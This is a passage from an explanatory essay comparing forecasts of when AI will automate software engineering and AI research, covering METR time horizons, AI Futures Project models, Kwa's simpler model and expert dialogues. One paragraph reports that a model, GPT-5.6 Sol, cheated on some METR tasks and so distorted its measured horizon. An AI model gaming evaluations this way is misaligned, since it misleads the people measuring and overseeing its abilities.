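Time saved also differs from value gained, and METR (2026) asked about the two separately in a survey published in May. A developer might use AI to write a tool in ten minutes that would have taken her a day, but if she would never have spent a day on it, she has not gained a day's worth of useful work.

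The pilot in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave all participants the same task, so they couldn't choose their own. They had eight hours of active work to make a model-training script run faster, and the pilot randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the pilot measures the improvement from one model to the next, not the total benefit of either. The task was also unusually easy to score, since anyone can time a script. The result doesn't show that Fable 5 would nearly double the speed of the engineer with the dental software, who spent much of her time finding out what to build.

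### Deciding and delivering

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think such work will keep engineers employed. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor 2026), they describe the job as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that better capabilities alone will not compress the other two.

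Arithmetic supports part of this. If deciding and delivering take half of an engineer's time and AI makes execution ten times faster, a 100-hour project takes 55 hours. If execution becomes instantaneous, the project still takes 50. The tenfold speedup brings almost all the benefit, and further progress in writing code hardly matters unless AI also helps with deciding and delivering.

Their evidence comes from layoffs. In one survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large staff cuts in anticipation of what AI would do, but only 2% had made them because of AI already in use. Since March 2025, New York has asked companies that announce mass layoffs to tick a box if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, one company had ticked the box, for 46 of about 25,000 workers.

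These figures are good evidence that AI had not replaced many engineers by mid-2026, but weak evidence for the title's claim that it won't. If no system yet met the job standard, companies had nothing to replace engineers with, and the figures can't show what will happen once a system does meet it. Layoff notices also don't count people whom companies never hired, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI affects employment mainly through slower hiring.

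In *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* (Second Thoughts, late 2025), Steve Newman, who helped create Google Docs, describes in more detail what current systems would have to learn. He compares two of his own projects. Newman and two friends built the first version of Google Docs in about four months, or one person-year of work. They could keep the whole system in their heads, and they fixed problems as they arose. His later company, Scalyr, took about 100 person-years to build software that searched huge quantities of computer records. With thousands of servers, fixing faults one at a time was hopeless, so engineers had to spot patterns and find single changes that removed a whole category of faults. When its largest customer left, the company needed months of discussion to settle on a new direction and years to carry it out.

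Newman argues that an engineer who finishes one part of a project also learns something about the rest. Twenty small hints from different parts may persuade her to change the whole design. If separate agents do the parts and then forget them, no one puts the hints together. Newman disagrees with forecasters who think that planning and correcting mistakes are the same skills at every scale, and that an AI able to handle a month's work could therefore soon handle a project of any size. He thinks the habits that helped him on Google Docs would often have hindered him at Scalyr.

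He concludes that software engineering will not be fully automated until AI can lead projects of 100 person-years, or 200,000 hours. At the time, the horizon was about two hours and doubling every seven months, a rate at which it would reach 200,000 hours in early 2035. If it doubled every four months, it would get there in the early 2030s. With a horizon of 40 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same calculation now gives mid-2030, but only for a 50% success rate on tidy work.

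Newman's standard is too high for most individual jobs, since few engineers lead anything so large, but it is reasonable for a company that wants to do without engineers. One reader of the essay replied that research projects at AI companies usually last three or four months and divide easily into parts, so AI research might be easier to automate than software engineering as a whole.

### Deciding is thinking too

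A supporter of the resource argument can answer that finding out why patients miss appointments and choosing a new direction for a company are both thinking. If the computability premise holds for proofs and programs, it holds for these too. Anyone who accepts the premise but believes that no increase in capability could automate such work has to explain what that work involves besides thought.

The learnability premise is harder to defend here. Scalyr changed direction once in ten years, and a learner that needs thousands of attempts can't practise on decisions like that. But human founders get few attempts too. They rely on what they have read, on other people's mistakes and on conversations with customers, and models have plenty of the first two. The public records of open-source projects also show which designs caused trouble years later, so developers could train models on those outcomes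 without waiting for new ones. Whether that would teach judgement about new cases is unknown. Epoch's results suggest that current models lack some of this judgement, though the chart-making task shows that the limits of what models can do change.

### Ability and permission

An engineer contributes accountability as well as thought. In *Coding is NOT solved*, the software engineer Ewerlöf (2026) argues that an AI can't be accountable because nobody can fine it or send it to prison. He accepts AI code that nobody has read in personal tools and prototypes, where mistakes do little harm. But in medicine, finance or aviation, he thinks a person has to answer for the code and therefore has to understand it.

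Accountability and understanding limit automation in different ways. When an employed engineer makes an expensive mistake, the employer usually pays, and it could also pay for an AI's mistakes. The law can change too. Linford (2026) reports in *Delaware reimagines the company for an age of AI agents* that Delaware has drafted a plan for a 30-month trial in which AI agents could run companies that own property and go to court through their members. But if a person has to understand everything the AI writes, that person's reading speed limits how much of it the company can use, however good the code is.

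A blind trial could separate what AI systems can do from what they are allowed to do, which layoff figures can't because they reflect both. A company would mix changes by AI systems with changes by its engineers, hide who made them, and compare how often reviewers accept them and how many problems they cause over the next two years. If the AI's work did as well, any remaining refusal to use it would be a matter of trust, law or habit. FrontierCode and Epoch's trial come closest to such a test, and both still find that AI systems fall short on ability.

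Permission should matter least inside AI companies, where a bug in an experiment wastes time and computing but seldom endangers anyone. An Automated Coder also doesn't have to meet the job standard, because it only has to be worth more to the leading AI company than that company's human software engineers. Researchers and managers could keep deciding what to build and taking responsibility for it, so an Automated Coder might arrive while hospitals and banks still had good reason to employ engineers.

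## How the premises shape the forecasts

People can accept all four premises and still disagree by decades about the date, because the premises imply only that enough resources will produce a thinking program. To get a date, a forecaster also has to choose a milestone, estimate the resources it requires and predict how fast the supply will grow. Forecasters who expect the same future can still give different dates for "human-level" AI if they choose different milestones, since an Automated Coder could arrive years before any AI can do an engineer's whole job.

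### Coding, research and every other job

The AI Futures Project's best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The forecast behind it, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), used a stricter milestone than the Automated Coder, called the superhuman coder. An AI company reaches this milestone when it could use 5% of its compute budget to run 30 times as many agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks on average 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

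The Superhuman AI Researcher milestone requires skill at deciding which experiments to run, which forecasters call research taste. Neither coding milestone requires it. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places the Superhuman AI Researcher roughly at the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Its last milestone before superintelligence is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work.

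The choice of milestone can matter more than anything else in a forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about two milestones. The median date was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", which outperforms people at every task, and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Some of the 69-year difference may be time for employers to adopt the machines, but much of it probably comes from the wording. If wording can move the median that far, a difference of two or three years between forecasters who use different milestones means very little.

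### The forecast behind *AI 2027*

In one of their two methods, Lifland and Jurkovic extended METR's trend in time horizons, starting from the 15-minute tasks that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could do with 80% reliability in March 2025. They assumed the horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder needed a horizon of about six working weeks, while Lifland thought it needed ten years on METR's kind of task. They then added some time for making the system fast and cheap enough.

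A six-week horizon is about 250 hours, which is a thousand times the starting point, or ten doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, the trend would reach six weeks at the end of 2028 and Lifland's ten years, or 20,000 hours, in the spring of 2031. But both forecasters put a probability of 40% or more on a trend that speeds up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. That trend would reach six weeks in August 2027 and ten years in April 2028.

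The doublings in the accelerating version take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then 3.65 and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 45 months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite at the end of 2028, so a forecaster who chooses this curve hardly needs to estimate what horizon the job requires. Lifland and Jurkovic considered it because the trend had recently become steeper and because, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems easier than going from one day to two. But a few data points could not establish that the doublings would keep getting shorter.

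The other method started from the date when AI would reach the top of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that software can score. Lifland, Jurkovic and professional forecasters from the firm FutureSearch then estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each remaining gap.

| Remaining gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
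| Very large programs | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything overlooked | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The professionals were the most optimistic about long tasks but much more pessimistic about everything else. Excluding the first row, their medians add up to 62 months, compared with 25 for Lifland and 17 for Jurkovic. (Medians don't strictly add, but the comparison is fair.) This method gave median dates of 2032 for the professionals, 2028 for Lifland and 2027 for Jurkovic. So the main disagreement was over work that tests like METR's leave out, and a longer time horizon would not have settled it.

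After the forecasters adjusted for factors outside the models, the medians were 2030 for Lifland, 2028 for Jurkovic and 2033 for FutureSearch. The *AI 2027* scenario was therefore faster than its forecasters' medians. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this estimate to about 75%.

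### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project replaced these methods with a single model at the end of 2025. *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old methods did, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less in the meantime. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's best-known forecaster, reversed some of that delay in the first months of the year, moving his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

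The model first used time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. By August its makers preferred coding uplift, because nobody knew which time horizon corresponded to the milestone, or whether any finite horizon did. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up an AI company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* subtracts 1 and assumes the remainder grows exponentially.

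Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus 1. That quantity has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so an Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028. Raising the required uplift to 32, as in the full model, delays the date by less than four months. The present uplift affects the date much more. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in April, which would bring the date forward to the autumn of 2027. Kokotajlo's lower bound of 1.04 would move it back to the spring of 2030.

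Kokotajlo was struck that separate calculations from time horizons, uplift and company revenue gave him nearly the same date. He had chosen the inputs before seeing the results, which makes deliberate tuning unlikely. But his general impression of how fast AI is improving could have influenced his guesses in all three calculations, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent measurements would be.

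In November the project moved its dates again because of new findings from METR. METR had found that progress at Anthropic was about 1.9 times as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Eighty per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a multiplier that high by November. All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

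They reached these dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the uplift reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028. They also took the thousands of histories their model had simulated and kept those in which AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in these was February 2027, but it was later when they also required the multiplier to have been only 1.2 in May.

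All these methods depend heavily on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures, so they could all be wrong together. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the revision, stresses that METR introduced the 80% share with the words "We guess". If the true share is 40%, AI is multiplying progress by less than 1.4. Filtering the simulations may also mislead, because a model that gave less than a 4% chance to something that then happened may have the wrong structure. If it does, the few runs that matched the event are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their error but reached no firm conclusion.

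### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa tried to find out how much of this complexity is necessary. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and doesn't use time horizons. Kwa left them out because one parameter, which determines whether each doubling of the horizon gets easier, could move the AI Futures Model's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

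The main quantity is *f*, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumed that the odds, *f* / (1 − *f*), grow as a power of effective compute:

*f* / (1 − *f*) = (*E* / *E*₀)^*v*

Here *E* is effective compute, *E*₀ is the amount at which AI can do half the tasks, and *v* measures how readily greater ability turns into automation. Kwa guessed that *f* was between 25% and 50% in January 2026. At 37.5%, the midpoint, the odds are 0.6, and at 99% they are 99, which is 165 times as high. If 1/*v* is 3, near the middle of Kwa's range, effective compute has to grow by 165³, or 4.5 million times. Kwa's starting rates were 2.6 times a year for compute and 5 times a year for better methods, which multiply to 13 times a year. If that combined rate stays constant, the growth takes six years, until the beginning of 2032. If 1/*v* is 2 the date is 2030, and if it is 4 the date is 2034.

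In the full model the growth rate changes, because AI contributes to research:

*S*′ = (*L* / (1 − *f*))^*α* × *C*^*ζ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

*S* is the efficiency of the best methods, and *S*′ is how fast it rises. *L* is human labour and *C* is compute. The exponents *α* and *ζ* measure how much research gains from labour and compute, and *β* measures how much harder improvements become as methods get better. People work only on what AI can't do, so once *f* reaches 99%, a hundred times as much human effort goes into each remaining task. But with *α* at about 0.2, which is typical of Kwa's assumptions, this makes research only 2.5 times as fast. Kwa also assumed compute would grow more slowly after 2029. The median date for 99% automation was 2032.

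The premises affect both models through the ceiling on *f*. In Kwa's model, *f* approaches 100% but never reaches it. In the AI Futures Model, the curve for coding has a ceiling of 105%, so AI can do all of the coding at some finite level of ability. Someone who rejects the current-methods premise for research taste might set the ceiling at 90%. In Kwa's model, people would then spend all their time on the last tenth of the work and get at most ten times as much of it done. Automation would never reach 99%, however fast compute grew.

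Kwa thinks any reasonable model will forecast superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That seems right for models built on these premises, but it can't persuade a skeptic who thinks a missing idea will stall progress.

### An extrapolation from the time horizon

People who accept the premises and trust METR's trend can still get very different dates from it. Until November, 16 hours was about the longest horizon METR could measure, because only 5 of its 228 tasks took people that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.4 doublings from 16. The horizon would reach that length in 12 months if it doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure, or in 24 months if it doubles every seven, METR's original figure. It would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in 25 months at the faster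 rate or 49 at the slower one.

METR's latest estimate of a 50% horizon is about 40 hours, for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The table starts from that figure and adds a stricter standard of 80% reliability. On the example curve used earlier to explain METR's method, a model's 80% horizon is a fifth of its 50% horizon, so the stricter standard requires another 2.3 doublings.

| Horizon required | Doublings from 40 hours | Date at 3.6 months each | Date at 7 months each |
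|---|---|---|---|
| Working month, 50% reliability | 2.1 | Spring 2027 | Late 2027 |
| Working month, 80% reliability | 4.4 | January 2028 | Spring 2029 |
| Working year, 50% reliability | 5.6 | Mid-2028 | Start of 2030 |
| Working year, 80% reliability | 8.0 | Early 2029 | Spring 2031 |

*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a study of whether companies will write their own software, finds a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, a little longer than 3.6 months. At that rate, AI could complete tasks that take a person a working year with 50% reliability in the autumn of 2028. Malo, Yu and Qiu describe their projections as extrapolation, not a forecast of what customers will do.

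Ryan Greenblatt wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that AI was unlikely to do month-long tasks with 80% reliability by the start of 2028. Extrapolating the faster trend now gives almost exactly that date. But Greenblatt also expected a further gap between that ability and full automation of AI research, and the new measurements are much less informative about the size of that gap.

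The *AI 2027* estimates give a rough idea of how much time such a gap adds. Lifland allowed 6 months for working from vague instructions without tests, and FutureSearch allowed 18. Adding these to the January 2028 date gives July 2028 and July 2029. Naam's comparison with OpenAI's and Google's internal records leads to a similar delay. Horizons extrapolated from tests were 33 to 41 times as long as those in real use. That difference is a little over five doublings, or about a year and a half at the faster rate. The delay is longer if the horizon in real use is also growing more slowly, as it appears to be in OpenAI's records.

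The starting point is also uncertain. In June, METR declined to give a reliable time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert reports that the model's horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. The highest and lowest figures are 4.6 doublings apart, or more than 16 months of progress.

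It is also unclear whether the horizon has to reach a year. Cotra points out that hardly any project is a single year-long task, because teams divide long projects into parts. If AI managers could do this well enough, agents that consistently completed 80-hour tasks might be able to handle projects of any size. If "consistently" means with 80% reliability, the faster trend reaches this point in September 2027. Cotra doubts that this approach would fully work, since dividing up a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. Steve Newman's standard is the ability to lead projects of 100 person-years, which the same trend reaches in mid-2030. The forecast therefore shifts by almost three years depending on whether long projects need somebody who understands the whole.

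### Where Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed

The forecasts in *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023, can be compared directly because all three participants estimated when AI could replace 99% of the jobs that people then did fully remotely. The median estimate was 4 years (about 2027) for Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, 13 years (about 2036) for Ajeya Cotra, and 40 years (about 2063) for Ege Erdil of Epoch AI.

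Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from the compute that AI would require, but Kokotajlo's estimate was several powers of ten lower. He gave less weight to comparisons with the brain, and he thought a model could learn long tasks from relatively few examples. He imagined training a model on 10¹⁴ examples of predicting the next moment, plus 10⁸ tasks lasting a million seconds each. If a moment is one second, the long tasks only double the total experience. If every example had to last between 10⁴ and 10⁶ seconds, as in the middle range of Cotra's older model, training would take 5,000 to 500,000 times as much experience. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, it would take about four to six more years to reach the compute needed.

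By the time of the dialogue, Cotra largely agreed with Kokotajlo about both points. She still expected a longer wait because models were poor at learning from what they had just read and easy to fool with hostile inputs. She had also seen that turning a clever model into a useful product takes a lot of tedious work. Developers could increase compute quickly for a few years by spending more, but after that they would have to wait for new chip factories. Kokotajlo thought AI would probably reach the milestone before that slowdown, while Cotra thought it would probably do so afterwards.

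Erdil gave only a 50% chance that a compute-based model captured all or most of what mattered. If it did, he said, he would more or less agree with Cotra. If it didn't, he saw no clear route to the milestone and expected a much longer wait. If, for example, the compute model implies an 85% chance within 40 years and the alternative implies 15%, weighting them equally gives 50%, which matches his median of 40 years. His median therefore combines two very different futures, rather than describing one in which scaling works slowly. The two futures differ in whether the current-methods premise holds.

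All three said they would expect AI much sooner if a model trained on one kind of video game could quickly learn another. GPT-6 Astra's performance in the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 comes close to that, although those games are small and abstract. Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, has since moved his median forecast for full automation to 2040.

### Premises and dates compared

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys panels of experts and of superforecasters (people with unusually good records on short-term questions), and it asked them about a milestone similar to the one in the dialogue. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when they expect AI to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The table lists their answers beside those of the named forecasters. The second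 column is partly an interpretation, because few of the forecasters discuss the premises under these names.

| Forecaster | Attitude to the premises | Milestone | Median or expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo (2026) | Accepts all four, and expects AI researchers to remove the remaining weaknesses | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 |
| Cotra (2023) | Accepts all four, but expects much practical work | 99% of remote jobs | 2036 |
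| Erdil (2026) | Doubts that AI can improve itself quickly with a fixed supply of compute | Full automation | 2040 |
| Patel (2026) | Thinks that current models lack basic learning abilities, but that AI will help to supply them | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) | Argue that greater ability alone will not replace engineers | Replacement of software engineers | None |
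| Expert panel (2026) | Varied | Nearly all non-physical work | 2050 |
| Superforecasters (2026) | Varied | Nearly all non-physical work | 2047 |

The two panels answered in April and May, before AI first solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. These are seven famous questions in mathematics that each carry a million-dollar prize. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2025 a quarter of the institute's experts gave only a 30% chance of AI solving one by 2040, while another quarter gave 81%. The result is a good reason to expect the panels' next dates to be earlier, though a mathematical proof is not much like most people's jobs. The review calls Narayanan and Kapoor "economic skeptics", who may expect capable AI quite soon but think the economy will take much longer to change. Their position is consistent with all four premises.

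None of the late dates in the table rests on the claim that computers can't think, and accepting the premises doesn't guarantee an early date. Suppose someone believes that resources decide everything but that developers will need the evolution anchor's roughly 10⁴¹ FLOP. They would expect to wait about 50 years if effective compute starts at 10²⁶ FLOP and doubles each year. Patel thinks that something is missing, yet expects AI to match the best experts by 2030.

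### Cotra's and Patel's changes of mind

In January, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026. Within weeks this looked too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 could solve, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours. In March she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by December. METR's figure for September was 40 hours, already far above her January forecast. But three or four more months at the present rate would bring it only to about 80 hours, so her March guess may turn out a little too high.

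This evidence changed Cotra's estimate of the growth rate but not her view of any premise, since she already believed that existing methods could probably reach the milestone with enough work. The same is largely true of the AI Futures Project's November revision, which came from a surprise about how much AI was already speeding up research.

Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast after seeing how fast AI had improved at well-defined problems in mathematics. For most of 2026, he would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. He thinks patient searching and combining of known ideas will achieve even more in AI research than in mathematics, because AI companies mainly want methods that measurably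 work. Mathematicians also want new concepts and good questions, which AI rarely supplies. As an example, he cites a friend's argument that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier from existing ideas.

Patel (2026) maintains his objection about learning on the job. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, he still describes AI as worse than people at almost everything and says that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. He once treated this missing ability as a reason to forecast a late date, but he now expects AI to help find it. The evidence persuaded him that current methods may be enough to automate the search for better ones, which would then do the work that current methods can't, though not that current methods are themselves enough for most work.

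Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that turning a vague goal into something measurable is most of the work. Patel answers that good measures already exist, such as a model's loss on unseen text or how quickly it masters a new game. But a search guided by loss alone would have missed one of the main advances of the past few years, because OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was far more capable than GPT-4o despite having about the same pretraining loss. A larger set of measures might have detected this advance, but someone would have to decide which measures to include.

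Erdil doubts the step that Patel now accepts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo discuss a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems with a fixed supply of compute keep finding better methods, and each improvement speeds up the search for the next. Kokotajlo thinks the chance of this producing AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 is above 50%, and Erdil puts it at 10% to 20%. Their positions don't match the old division between believers in computation and believers in ideas. The earliest dates now depend on AI finding ideas faster than anyone can build data centres, and Erdil expects a longer wait because he doubts that ideas can advance so far without more resources.

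Their predictions for 2027 are a partial test. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence, while Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for computer games, and can control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
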